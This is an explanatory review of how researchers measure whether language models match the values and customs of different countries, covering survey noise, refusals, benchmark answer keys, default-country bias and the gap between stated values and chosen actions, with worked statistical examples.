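$$\frac{\sqrt{0.52^2 + 0.45^2}}{0.54} \approx 1.3$$

Recalculating the whole table this way leaves about 37 of the 117 pairs above 1. For the two GPT models, the differences between wordings already include some random variation from sampling, which the original formula partly counts twice.

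### What the ratio depends on

Because the "signal" is the spread between models, not countries, a model's ratio can change even if the model stays the same. Suppose three models average 7, 8 and 9 on a ten-point question. Their standard deviation is 1, so a model with a noise of 1.5 has a ratio of 1.5 and fails. If the researcher adds a fourth model that averages 2, the standard deviation rises to 3.1, the ratio falls to about 0.5, and the same model passes.

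This could matter more as models improve. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' preferences were more similar to one another. If that also holds for survey answers, a study of only the strongest models would have less "signal", and its ratios would rise even if the models' answers were no noisier.

A clearly unstable model can also pass on this ratio. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answer on whether homosexuality is justifiable differed from its answer to the first wording in 25 of the 29 others. Its ratio on this question was still only 0.57, because the 12 models disagreed so much. A researcher deciding whether a model is closer to Sweden or to Jordan would need to compare the model's noise with the difference between those countries. Khan and colleagues' benchmark of 0.114 is better in this respect because it comes from countries.

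A ratio above 1 describes a single answer. Averaging reduces random noise, so the average of 30 independent answers varies only about a fifth as much as one answer. But averaging doesn't remove consistent effects of wording, such as the effect of tone. Friendly and combative prompts both tended to move models towards self-expression and secular values. The largest shift, the 2.4 map units mentioned earlier, was for Mistral 7B, a small model, while Qwen2.5-3B moved by only 0.11.

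Some of the variation between wordings may also be a reasonable response to different questions. "Average human being" and "world citizen" describe different people, and surveys of the two groups would probably give different results. Counting all of this variation as noise makes the models look less reliable than they are.

### Refusals on the most telling questions

Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion in all 30 wordings. AceGPT, the model with extra Arabic training, refused the question on national pride in all 30 and often refused others. Nguyen and Ahmad left both models off the map because placing a model requires answers to all ten questions.

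Data lost to refusals isn't missing at random. Developers are likely to train models to be careful about sexuality, abortion and religion, and questions on these subjects do much to separate countries on the map. Dropping these questions therefore leaves a test of subjects on which countries differ less. Wightman and colleagues lost eight questions this way.

Partial refusals are easier to miss. Mistral 7B's ratio on homosexuality was 0, which suggests perfect stability, but the model gave a usable answer to only 25 of the 30 wordings. AceGPT's ratio of 5.56 on abortion, the highest in the study, was calculated from five usable answers from the ten repeats and nine from the 30 wordings.

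Filling in a model's missing answers can create a spurious result. When Nguyen and Ahmad replaced AceGPT's missing answer on national pride with a neutral value, the model came out nearest to countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe, with no Middle Eastern or North African country nearby. They don't treat this as a real position because it depends on an answer the model never gave.

Rewording a question to avoid refusals can also make results noisier. In an earlier run, the researchers asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT had refused to answer the survey's own question on how important God is. The reworded question was the noisiest of the ten, with a median ratio of 1.45. When they restored the survey's wording, the median fell to 0.95.

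A more cautious approach is to report the refusal rate and the range of possible averages. Suppose a model answers 8 on a ten-point question in 60% of wordings and refuses in the rest. Counting every refusal as a 1 gives an average of 5.2, and counting every refusal as a 10 gives 8.8. A claim about the model's position is safe only if it holds throughout that range.

### The lean towards self-expression

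Despite the noise, all ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map fell on its self-expression side under the neutral prompts, as the GPT models had in Tao and colleagues' study. Their horizontal positions ranged from 0.88 for Gemma 2 2B to 6.05 for GPT-4o-mini, with GPT-4o at 3.66 and the dividing line at 0. Their vertical positions ranged from −1.72, on the traditional side, to 3.96, on the secular side.

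The lean is therefore much better established than any model's exact position. A shift of one or two units can change which country is closest to GPT-4o, but it wouldn't move the model to the other side of the map. The lean is less secure for models closer to the line, such as Gemma 2 2B, and the finding doesn't cover the two models that refused.

The cause of the lean is less clear. Tao and colleagues attributed it to the models' training text. Nguyen and Ahmad doubt this because four models from Chinese developers leaned the same way, and they suggest that the survey method may be responsible. But those models may also have learned from large amounts of English text, and every question in the study was in English. Asking the same models in Chinese, using the survey's official translation, would help separate the effect of the language from the effect of training.

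## Tasks whose right answer depends on the country

Some tests have right answers that depend on the country, unlike survey questions about values, where researchers can only compare a model's replies with people's. For example, a model might have to name a typical Greek holiday dish, judge whether a guest in Egypt behaved politely, or decide whether a remark would offend people in India. Researchers usually score accuracy and compare it between countries to see whom a model serves badly. The scores and the gaps between countries depend on who wrote the answer key and what they did when local people disagreed.

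### Answer keys and local disagreement

Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) built *BLEnD* from questions that local people in 16 countries and regions wrote about food, sport, family, education, holidays and work. They turned these into 500 templates, such as what preschool children commonly eat as a snack, and collected answers from five people in each place. On average, only 3.16 of the five people gave the most popular answer. A model gets a point if its answer matches one that any of the five gave.

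*CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) was much stricter. Annotators wrote more than 3,000 multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's help, and five local people checked each one. The test includes only the 1,696 questions on which at least four of the five agreed, and it covers 45 countries and regions.

Suppose three of five people say that children snack on fruit, one says biscuits and one says yoghurt. Myung and colleagues' rule accepts all three answers, while Chiu and colleagues' rule drops the question. Accepting every answer makes the test easier for countries whose people disagree more. Dropping disputed questions leaves only those on which people seem to agree, and five votes are weak evidence of agreement. If a country divides 60 to 40 between two answers, there is a 42% chance that at least four of five people agree, including a 9% chance that they agree on the minority's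 answer.

The four-vote rule can also inflate the human score. People whose votes set an answer key this way will match it at least 80% of the time on average, because the rule removes questions with less agreement. If CulturalBench's human score of 92.4% comes from the same annotators, it doesn't show how well other local people would do.

In BLEnD, 16 models from 2024 or earlier averaged 79% on questions about the United States in English and 12% on questions about Ethiopia in Amharic. This gap reflects both knowledge of Ethiopia and skill in Amharic, and for the countries with the least online text, models did better in English than in the local language. Comparing South and North Korea avoids most of this problem because both sets of questions were in Korean. GPT-4 scored 32 points lower on North Korea, although the researchers had trouble finding North Koreans to write the answer key.

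### Guessing, and questions with several answers

Chiu and colleagues scored the same questions in two ways. In the easy version, the model picks one of four options. In the hard version, it judges each option true or false and gets a point only if all four judgements are right. OpenAI's o1, the best model at the time, scored 89.6% on the easy version and 61.4% on the hard one.

The researchers suspected that models were guessing on the easy version, so they ran a program that never saw the question. It picked the option closest in meaning to the country's name, such as chopsticks for China, and got 40.4% right, compared with 25% for random guessing.

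Still, much of the fall from 89.6% to 61.4% comes from requiring all four judgements to be right. If the judgements are independent and each is right with probability $p$, a model earns the point with probability $p^4$. With a score of 61.4%, o1 may therefore have been right on about 89% of single judgements. Questions with more than one right answer give stronger evidence of stereotyped knowledge. For example, Chinese people use spoons as well as chopsticks. On the hard version, models averaged 20.9% on these questions, compared with 49.6% on questions with one right answer. For people, the difference was only 6 points.

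### Etiquette with and without the rule

*NORMAD* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) tests models on etiquette in 75 countries. Its customs come from the Cultural Atlas, a reference site that Australian organisations created to teach the public about other cultures. GPT-4 turned these customs into short stories without place names, and the corrected release has 2,615 of them. For each story, the model has to answer yes, no or neither when asked whether a character's action is socially acceptable.

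In one story, Michael eats everything on his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The right answer is no, and the model sees one of three contexts:

| Context | What the model sees besides the story |
|---|---|
| Rule | Guests should leave a little food to show appreciation and that there was plenty |
| Value and country | Egypt, and appreciation of the host's effort |
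| Country only | Egypt |

The task is mostly reading comprehension when the model is given the rule, but it has to know the custom when it is given only the country. In 2024, GPT-4 scored 87.6% with the rule, while the best models scored 59 to 63% with the value and country and 51 to 56% with the country alone. People scored 95.6% with the rule and 91.6% with the value and country, but for the second score, people from India, China and South Korea judged only 36 stories about their own countries. Rao and colleagues did not test people with the country alone.

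Local people had little part in checking the finished stories. Workers from the United States, Mexico and India reviewed 300 of them and approved 84% of the links between custom, rule, story and label. The answer key partly reflects local views, because the Atlas draws on interviews with community members, but the Atlas records only the dominant customs in each country.

### Two judgements in one answer

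About 30% of the stories have "neither" as the right answer. In one of these, Maria arrives early, greets her host warmly and thanks her before leaving. The story is paired with a rule about dressing neatly, which has nothing to do with what Maria did, so the right answer is "neither".

When the prompt gives only a country, it leaves out the dress rule, which is the reason to answer "neither". It describes a polite guest and names Peru, but the choice of Peru is incidental, since the story was originally written for Austria. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model from 2026, answered "neither" when given the rule, "yes" when given the value and Peru, and "no" when given only Peru.

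Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue in *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, an audit of this test, that the single answer combines two judgements: whether the norm applies to the action (applicability) and whether the action follows the norm (conformity). They tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and five small open models. Average accuracy on the original question fell from 78.4% when models were given the rule to 54.6% when they were given only the country. The share of "neither" stories that models recognised fell from 47% to 5%, which accounts for just over half of the loss. Most of the rest came from models accepting behaviour that breaks a local custom.

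Singh and colleagues then tested the two judgements separately. For applicability, they asked only whether the rule, or the country's norms, had a bearing on the action. For conformity, they allowed only yes or no, and used only the 1,818 stories to which the rule applied. They scored both with Youden's J:

$$J = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1$$

For applicability, sensitivity is the share of the 797 "neither" stories that a model correctly calls irrelevant to the norm, and specificity is the share of the other 1,818 that it correctly calls relevant. J is their sum minus 1, so a perfect model scores 1. A model that calls every story relevant is right 70% of the time, but its J is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, the same as for guessing. A model that correctly identifies 60% of the irrelevant stories and wrongly calls 10% of the relevant ones irrelevant scores 0.6 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.5.

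| Youden's J | Rule | Value and country | Country only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicability, seven-model average | 0.629 | 0.237 | 0.045 |
| Conformity, seven-model average | 0.876 | 0.679 | 0.534 |
| Applicability, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.807 | 0.513 | 0.150 |
| Conformity, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.965 | 0.935 | 0.878 |
| Applicability, GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.808 | 0.381 | 0.110 |
| Conformity, GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.964 | 0.719 | 0.568 |

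When given only the name of a country, the models judged applicability little better than chance but judged conformity far better. The low applicability score is weak evidence that the models lack cultural knowledge. Peru surely has norms about greeting a host, so a sensible person would say they are relevant to Maria's behaviour, but that answer would be wrong according to the answer key.

This changes how to read the original scores. A model that never answered "neither" but judged every other story correctly would score 69.5%. Given only the country, Gemini scored 65.3%. It recognised none of the "neither" stories but was right on 94% of the rest, so its score is close to the highest that knowledge of etiquette alone could earn. GPT-5.6 Luna's 55.9% does reflect gaps in that knowledge. Of 22 stories in which a character breaks a Latin American custom about gifts, it accepted 19, while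 Gemini accepted one.

Rewording the question didn't solve the problem. Explaining that "neither" means the norm doesn't apply raised recognition of these stories from 47% to 80% when models were given the rule, but only from 5% to 17% when they were given just the country. It also led models to answer "neither" more often when the norm did apply. A vague sentence that only permitted the answer raised recognition with the rule to 66%, so more than half of the increase from 47% to 80% may have come from permission rather than explanation.

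Asking two questions works only if a model judges each one separately. When shown the rule, the five small models called it irrelevant 38 percentage points more often if the character broke it than if the character followed it, although it was equally relevant in both cases. Their applicability scores therefore partly measure conformity. The two larger models showed no such gap. Singh and colleagues recommend reporting the two scores separately, along with this gap. They did not collect new human judgements, so it is still unknown how people would do if given only a country's name.

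Rao and colleagues had also found that the best models did better on English-speaking countries than on African and Islamic ones. In the audit, when models were given only the country, they averaged 55% for the first group and 50% for the second. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the test gives only weak evidence of that gap in the models it covered.

### Knowing a norm and using it

Arif and colleagues built CultureLens to test whether models use the customs they know. It contains 9,261 situations in 75 countries, also drawn from the Cultural Atlas. For each situation, a model either chose between two actions or gave advice in its own words. Two other models graded the advice against the documented custom. Some prompts included a false claim about the custom, such as that people in Indonesia open presents immediately.

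| Answers that fit the custom | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice, country named | 75.6% | 83.7% | 87.3% |
| Advice, country named | 58.2% | 63.2% | 74.5% |
| Choice, false claim added | 36.0% | 29.1% | 44.0% |
| Advice, false claim added | 17.6% | 16.2% | 42.9% |

Arif and colleagues conclude that models choose the right behaviour far more often than they produce it. The raw figures support this, but guessing would get half of these choices right, as with the yes-or-no questions about taboos. After correcting for guessing, Qwen's 87.3% means that it knew about 75% of the customs, almost exactly the share of its advice that fitted them. The corrected figure is 67% for Gemma, which nearly closes the gap, and 51% for Llama, which reverses it. Models can also give suitable advice by luck, so the comparison can't show how often they fail to use what they know.

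The false claims provide much better evidence. They made all three models' advice worse than when the prompt named no country. The researchers then blocked Llama and Gemma from using the false claim while writing their answers. The share of suitable advice rose from 18% to 58% for Llama and from 14% to 67% for Gemma. These shares are about the same as when the prompt never contained the claim, which shows that both models had the knowledge but the claim had overridden it.

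Models are sometimes right to follow a claim in the prompt. A user who says that their Indonesian relatives open presents immediately is a better source on those relatives than the Cultural Atlas. Following the claim is a problem when it comes from a search result that is wrong. Training the models on examples with false claims raised the share of suitable advice under such claims to between 85 and 93%, even for countries left out of the training. It also made the models slightly less likely to follow true claims, so they might be a little less likely to accept what that user says.

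### Rubrics and filtered questions

A key with one short answer can't mark an explanation of a poem or a temple's design. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a test that uses rubrics instead. A rubric is a list of things that a good answer should include or avoid, each worth a number of points. The test has 2,278 questions in 12 languages, including Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The 261 Indian experts who wrote them include journalists, scholars and artists, and they cover ten fields, from food to law. A model checks each answer against the expert's criteria:

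$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points for the criteria met}}{\text{points available}}$$

If an answer meets criteria worth 5 and 2 points but misses one worth 3, it scores 70%. This scoring gives credit for partial knowledge and doesn't require particular wording. However, the answer key depends on what an expert thinks a good answer contains. Other experts reviewed the questions and asked for changes until they could approve them, so the score doesn't reflect any disagreement between experts.

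OpenAI kept only the questions that most of its strongest models at the time had failed. Those models were GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for some questions, GPT-5. This leaves room for later models to improve, but it distorts comparisons. Suppose two models can each answer half of a pool of questions and their failures are unrelated. If a researcher keeps only the questions the first model failed, that model scores 0% on the finished test, while the second still scores 50%.

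OpenAI warns that the filtering could put its own models at a disadvantage against other companies' models and make GPT-5's relative performance harder to judge. It intends the test mainly for measuring progress within a family of models. But filtering can exaggerate that progress too, because a new model no better than GPT-4o would score higher if it failed on different questions. At launch, OpenAI reported that its models had improved significantly over the previous two years but still had substantial room for improvement. A low score doesn't show that a model knows little about India, because the easier questions have been removed. The test also can't show whether a model is better in Tamil than in Hindi, because each language has different questions.

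### Tests made for one culture

BLEnD uses much the same questions for every country. This helps researchers compare countries, but it also produces odd questions, such as what Chinese people eat at Thanksgiving. Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026) object in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* that such questions invite stereotypes. They also criticise tests about famous artists and novelists, because every model has been trained on online text about them.

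Nine undergraduates hired for the project wrote questions about Portugal under strict rules. Each question needed one short, factual answer that anyone who had grown up and gone to school in Portugal would know. The question couldn't mention Portugal, and its answer had to differ from the one people in Brazil or another Portuguese-speaking country would give. Ideally, ChatGPT would get it wrong. One acceptable question was "In what year did the republican revolution take place?"

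The finished test has 327 questions. Branco and colleagues compared it with 232 questions from BLEnD that they had adapted to Portugal:

| Model | New test, question only | New test, told to assume Portugal | Adapted BLEnD, question only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.8% | 77.7% | 55.2% |
| Gervásio 70B | 39.8% | 60.9% | 51.7% |
| Llama 70B | 25.7% | 63.3% | 50.0% |

Gervásio is a version of Llama with extra training for Portuguese. It beat Llama by 14 points on the new test but by only 2 on the adapted BLEnD questions. Branco and colleagues take this as evidence that their design better identifies models specialised in a culture.

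But when the prompt told both models to assume Portugal, Llama did slightly better than Gervásio, and the same happened with smaller versions of the two. The extra training seems to have taught Gervásio which country to assume rather than more about that country, though this is still useful to people in Portugal. Assuming another country can also be reasonable. Brazil has about 20 times as many people as Portugal, so a model that can't tell the two varieties of Portuguese apart would usually be right to assume that a question comes from Brazil.

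The rules also limit what the test can cover. Questions about kings, elections and revolutions have undisputed answers, but they test something close to the encyclopaedic knowledge that Branco and colleagues criticise. Most questions about manners and habits don't have the single factual answer the rules require, because people disagree about them.

*JUBAKU* (2026) found a similar difference between local and adapted tests in Japan. Japanese annotators wrote dialogues designed to bring out local stereotypes. Nine Japanese models chose the unbiased reply in 23% of them, compared with 91% for people. The models did better on three tests adapted from English. Random guessing would have scored 50%, so the low score is partly because the annotators succeeded in writing dialogues that mislead models.

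In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) let local people choose the situations as well as the answers. Their dataset, Re3Culture, covers more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. GPT-5.2 first screened the questions for realistic conflicts between values. Participants then answered only those they rated as important, distinctive of their culture and true to life. They ranked the values involved, wrote a response and listed what someone should avoid.

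Participants answered separately for their own views and for what they thought their community expected. The two sets of answers were similar but not the same, so anyone writing an answer key has to specify which set it represents. Models that played members of these communities usually came closer to the perceived expectations than to people's own views.

Recording participants' values as well as their responses reveals differences that an answer key containing only responses would miss. For example, one participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation, but the first cared most about accuracy and the second about public safety and social order.

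Re3Culture also gives a reason not to write answer keys from survey data. Participants' answers to a standard values questionnaire predicted which of two values they would rank higher in a concrete situation only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. A language model had sorted the values that participants named into the questionnaire's ten categories, and any mistakes it made would make the predictions look less accurate than they were. Even so, participants' priorities clearly depended on the subject. On average, they ranked conformity above independence in questions about law and rights, but well below it in questions about their own life choices.

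### Questions that name no country

Some tests record which country a model chooses to write about, and have no right answer for any one country. Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, put 1,320 open questions to eight models in each of 24 languages. A typical question was which values shape family life in an unspecified place, and the prompt told the model to choose the place. The models were mostly from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek V3.2. Another model identified the countries in each answer.

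The models chose countries that have the question's language as an official language in 43 to 78% of cases, depending on the model. Among other countries, five models mentioned Japan most often, two mentioned the United States most often, and Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned the two equally often.

"Obsessed" is too strong for the overall result, since there were only about 5 mentions of Japan per 100 answers, excluding answers in Japanese. But Japan came up often in some languages. In English, there were about 27 mentions of Japan per 100 answers, compared with 31 for all the English-speaking countries together. In Hausa, a West African language, there were 0.3. The prompts asked for an example, and a person might also choose Japan because its customs are distinctive and well known. The results show which cultures come up first when a model is asked for an example, which may have little to do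 with whose values or customs shape its advice.

Factual questions produce a pull towards the United States instead. Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, asked 32 models 44 questions such as the legal drinking age, in 12 languages and without naming a country. They measured American bias in the 11 languages other than English as

$$B_{US} = P_{\text{observed}} - P_{\text{expected}}$$

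where $P_{\text{observed}}$ is the share of responses that contain the American answer and $P_{\text{expected}}$ is how often that answer is also correct in the countries where people speak the language. The averages were 50% and 26%, which gives a bias of 0.24.

Most of this bias came from extra information rather than wrong answers. The model gave a correct local answer and added the American one in 17.5% of responses, and replaced the local answer with the American one in 6.5%. Replacing the local answer is clearly a failure, but listing the rules in several countries may be a sensible response to an ambiguous question, and it still counts as bias if the list includes the United States.

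Both studies suggest that the bias comes largely from the later stages of training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions. Mor-Lan and colleagues found a stronger American bias in models with this training than in the same models without it. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues found that clear signs of a preference for particular countries first appeared after training on example conversations, not after the initial training on large amounts of text.

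A model's default answers can match its own estimates of what Americans think better than they match what Americans actually think. Eriksson and colleagues asked four models questions about everyday norms without naming a society. Three models gave ratings that were closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth, the United States was second closest. But when they compared the default ratings with what people in 90 societies had said, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th in closeness.

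## What a few tests can say about the rest

Someone who reads that a model fits Egypt well usually wants to know how it will handle questions and tasks that nobody tested. Extrapolating from the tested ones can fail even when the test is sound, because a model may match a country's views on religion but not on politics, or give that country's survey answers but then give advice that doesn't reflect those answers.

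### From some questions to others

Khan and colleagues tested extrapolation with Hofstede's six dimensions. They took 65 countries with complete scores, divided them at random among five models, and had each model answer the questionnaire as people from its 13 countries. They then used k-means, a standard clustering method, to group countries with similar scores, using all six dimensions and then every possible subset. They reasoned that if a few dimensions gave the same clusters as all six, a country's position on those few would be a good guide to its position on the rest. They did this separately for the human scores and the models' scores.

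They compared clusterings with the adjusted Rand index, which looks at every pair of countries and checks whether both clusterings put the pair together:

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{b - e}{\frac{1}{2}(n_1 + n_2) - e} \qquad e = \frac{n_1 n_2}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of pairs that each clustering puts together, $b$ is the number that both put together, and $e$ is the value of $b$ expected by chance. Identical clusterings score 1 and random ones score about 0. Suppose one clustering of six countries is {A, B, C} and {D, E, F}, and another is {A, B} and {C, D, E, F}. Of the 15 pairs, the first clustering puts 6 together, the second puts 7 together, and 4 are together in both. The number expected by chance is 2.8, so the index is 1.2 / 3.7, or 0.32. This is much lower than the share of pairs the clusterings treat alike, 10 of 15, because unrelated clusterings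 also agree on many pairs.

The index was close to chance with few dimensions and rose above 0.8 with more, for both people and models. The choice of dimensions mattered too. In the human data, selections that included indulgence matched the full clustering better, and selections that included masculinity matched it worse. Khan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating from a few dimensions is unreliable.

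Each selection of dimensions is part of the full set it is compared with, so the rise to 0.8 is not evidence that extrapolation works. If the six dimensions were unrelated and equally spread out, the squared distance between two countries on $k$ dimensions would still have a correlation of $\sqrt{k/6}$ with their squared distance on all six. That is 0.41 for one dimension, 0.71 for three and 0.91 for five, even though no dimension would help to predict any other. Comparing clusters from three dimensions with clusters from the other three would avoid the overlap.

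The low scores for few dimensions reflect how countries differ rather than how well models fit them, because countries that are alike on one dimension often differ on another. A model that reproduced all of Hofstede's scores perfectly would get the same low scores as the human data, even though its fit on any one dimension would perfectly predict its fit on the others. The models' clusters are also hard to interpret because each model answered for different countries, so a cluster may group countries because the same model answered for them rather than because their cultures are alike.

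A direct test would measure each model's distance from each country on two sets of questions and correlate the two sets of distances. If models that are close to Egypt on family are also close to it on politics, researchers can extrapolate from one topic to the other. Some evidence suggests that they often can't. According to Khan and colleagues, Santurkar and colleagues found that two early OpenAI models with mostly liberal opinions gave notably conservative ones on religion. Wedgwood and colleagues' country prompts likewise worked much better on religion than on trust in institutions.

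### One question or 260

*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, published in September 2026, rests on a single World Values Survey question: how important God is in the respondent's life, from 1 to 10. Three small models answered it as 63 types of people, defined by country, sex, age and education, with 100 answers for each type. The survey's seventh wave did not cover Poland, so Slovakia stood in for the home country of the Polish model. These are the average Wasserstein distances, scaled from 0 to 1:

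| Model | China | Slovakia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B (Polish) | 0.173 | 0.249 | 0.288 |
| Gemma 3 12B (American) | 0.199 | 0.306 | 0.293 |
| Qwen3 4B (Chinese) | 0.436 | 0.286 | 0.348 |

No model was closest to its home country, and the Chinese model, Qwen, was furthest from the Chinese. On this question, though, a model can get close to the Chinese average just by answering at the low end of the scale. The average is 2.8 and 52% of the Chinese answered 1, so a model that always answered 1 would be (2.8 − 1) / 9 = 0.20 away. Qwen mostly answered 7 or 8, which is a clear error about religion in China, but it could still be the closest of the three models on family or the economy. The paper acknowledges that its findings may not hold for other values.

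The researchers picked this question partly because it separated the three countries more than the other candidates did, so a model that gives every country the same answer will have larger errors on it than on a typical question. Khan and colleagues recommend registering study designs in advance, which would at least stop researchers from choosing a question after seeing the results.

In the same study, the researchers tested extrapolation by training Bielik on how five groups of Americans had answered 236 questions unrelated to religion. Its distance from those groups on the God question then fell by 16.8% on average, which the paper treats as cultural learning that carried over to a new subject. But the trained model also moved closer to 20 of the 23 Slovak groups and further from 20 of the 23 Chinese groups. It moved closer to six of the 12 other American groups and further from the other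 six. A general shift towards higher numbers would explain all of these changes, even if the model had learned nothing about Americans.

More questions make a comparison steadier, and the improvement is easy to calculate. Suppose the gap between two models' scores varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error of the average gap over $n$ independent questions is

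$$SE = \frac{0.2}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The standard error is 0.2 for one question, 0.063 for 10 and 0.012 for 260. If one model leads by an average of 0.05 on 10 questions, the other could easily do better on the next 10, because the 95% margin is about ±0.12. With 260 questions the margin is ±0.024, so the same lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

Survey questions are rarely independent. A model that overstates how important God is to people will probably also overstate how often they pray. If the questions fall into topics of $m$ questions each, and the gaps within a topic have a correlation of $\rho$, the number of independent questions they are worth is

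$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With 260 questions, 20 on each of 13 topics, and a correlation of 0.3 between questions on the same topic, the effective number of questions is 39. The standard error is 0.032, more than twice what it would be if the questions were independent. Adding a new topic therefore reduces the error more than adding questions to an existing one. The calculation covers only questions like those in the survey, and adding more rating scales won't show how a model replies to someone who asks for advice about a marriage.

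### From stated values to conduct

In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) tested whether models choose actions that fit the values they state. They combined 12 countries, 11 topics such as work and religion, and 56 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. For each combination, a language model wrote one action that expressed the value and one that rejected it, making 14,784 actions. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, then stated whether they agreed with each value for each country and topic and, separately, chose between the two actions.

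The results look alarming. On a scale where 1 is perfect consistency, GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.56 and GPT-3.5 averaged 0.18. But the stated value and the chosen action conflicted in only 14 to 19% of cases. The scores are low because of the measure, called F1, which here counts only rejected values as successes:

$$F_1 = \frac{2b}{2b + m}$$

where $b$ is the number of cases in which a model rejected the value both times and $m$ is the number of conflicts. Models accepted most values, so $b$ is small, and the many cases in which they accepted a value both times don't count at all. Shen and colleagues point out that random answers would score about 0.3. The other figures in this table are approximate calculations from their published counts:

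| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Value and action match | 85% | 81% |
| F1, counting rejected values | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| F1, counting accepted values | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.47 | 0.14 |

Kappa is the fairest summary because it corrects for chance agreement. By this measure, GPT-4o-mini was moderately consistent and GPT-3.5 was barely consistent. GPT-3.5's stated answers rejected about a fifth of the values, but it chose the rejecting action only about 3% of the time.

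Some of the conflicts may come from the actions rather than the models. People from the relevant cultures checked a sample of 90 and judged 88% of the actions correct. In one case, a model rejected "social power" at work in India and then chose to make decisions for its team, delegate tasks and enforce deadlines, which many managers who dislike dominating others also do.

Several models scored lower for African and Asian countries. GPT-4o-mini's average F1 was 0.63 for the United States and Canada and 0.50 for India, Pakistan and the Philippines. A lower F1 can mean more conflicts, but it can also mean that the model rejected fewer values. The share of conflicts in each country would show whether conflicts were more common where scores were lower.

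Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared models with people in *Knowing But Not Doing*. They took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 write possible actions, each expressing one of Schwartz's ten broad values, such as security or benevolence. This gave 15,000 questions with four options each. Five American and five Chinese models answered these questions and a standard 40-item values questionnaire. Fifty-five people born and living in the United States each answered the same questionnaire and a small selection of the questions, and 47 of them passed the attention checks.

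The values that ranked highest in the questionnaire were only weakly related to those that ranked highest in the choices, with a correlation of 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people. Each correlation is based on only ten values, so both are statistically consistent with no relationship or with a fairly strong one. The study gives no good reason to think that models are worse than people in this respect.

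The link between the two can be weak for reasons other than a failure to act on one's values. One of the requests comes from a parent whose former partner plans to introduce their three-year-old to a new girlfriend without discussing it first, although the parents had agreed to do so. The options include insisting on being consulted in future, proposing a meeting to clarify the agreement, and concentrating on how much the child will enjoy the day. Someone who cares deeply about tradition might still recommend the meeting because it is good advice. If some values tend to produce better advice than others, nearly everyone will favour the same options whatever they value.

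That would also help to explain why the study's ten models made almost identical choices, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair, and why their average correlated at 0.99 with the average of the human choices. Individual people differed far more, with correlations from −0.79 to 0.98, but part of that variation is noise. Each person answered only about 107 questions, so the estimate of how often they chose a given value has a margin of error of up to 15 percentage points. People also gave the same answer to a repeated question only 69% of the time.

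American and Chinese models made the same choices, but this can't show whose culture those choices fit, because all the scenarios were in English and all the participants were American. The models' uniformity is a cultural problem only if people in China would choose differently, in which case the Chinese models fit them badly.

Neither study measured whether a model that matches a country's survey answers also makes the choices that people there would make. Testing this would require people in each country to complete both the survey and the choices. Recruiting the 55 Americans cost $1,303, so doing the same in 60 countries would cost about $78,000 at the same rates, before translation. The models' choices would at least be steadier than their questionnaire scores, since rewording the prompt changed the scores by 9.3% on average and how often the models chose each value by 2.5%.

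### From surveys to tasks

If survey answers carried over to practical tasks, training a model on a country's answers should improve its judgement of what offends people there. Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, tested this for ten cultures, most of them single countries. For each culture, they used World Values Survey data to train an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that changes how a model behaves. They then tested the adapted models on 68,607 texts from 59 datasets in which people had labelled offensive content.

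The base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has not been trained to follow instructions, improved from an average F1 of 23.8% to 27.2%. Its share of invalid answers, such as nonsense or replies that ignored the question, also fell from 20.1% to 14.7%. If F1 rises in proportion to the share of valid answers, this fall accounts for about half of the gain. The instruction-tuned version's share of invalid answers fell from 21.2% to 10.8%, but its F1 dropped from 30.0% to 28.0%, so its judgements seem to have got worse.

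The researchers also asked whether each adapter was best for its own culture. They measured this with a distinctiveness score:

$$\text{C-DIST} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{M_{i,i}}{\max_j M_{j,i}}$$

where $M_{j,i}$ is the F1 of culture $j$'s adapter on culture $i$'s test and $n$ is the number of cultures. If every adapter is the best one for its own culture, the score is 1. For the instruction-tuned Llama, it was 0.76, and the paper concludes that survey training makes cultures too alike.

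But the formula can't detect sameness. Take two cultures and three invented pairs of adapters:

| Adapters | F1 on own culture | F1 on the other culture | C-DIST | Own minus other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised | 60 | 30 | 1.00 | 30 |
| Identical | 45 | 45 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Swapped | 30 | 60 | 0.50 | −30 |

Identical adapters get a perfect score because they tie for best on every test. A score of 0.76 therefore means that the adapters differ, but that another culture's adapter often beats the culture's own. Subtracting the other adapters' F1 from that of the culture's own adapter would show whether its own does better, the same or worse.

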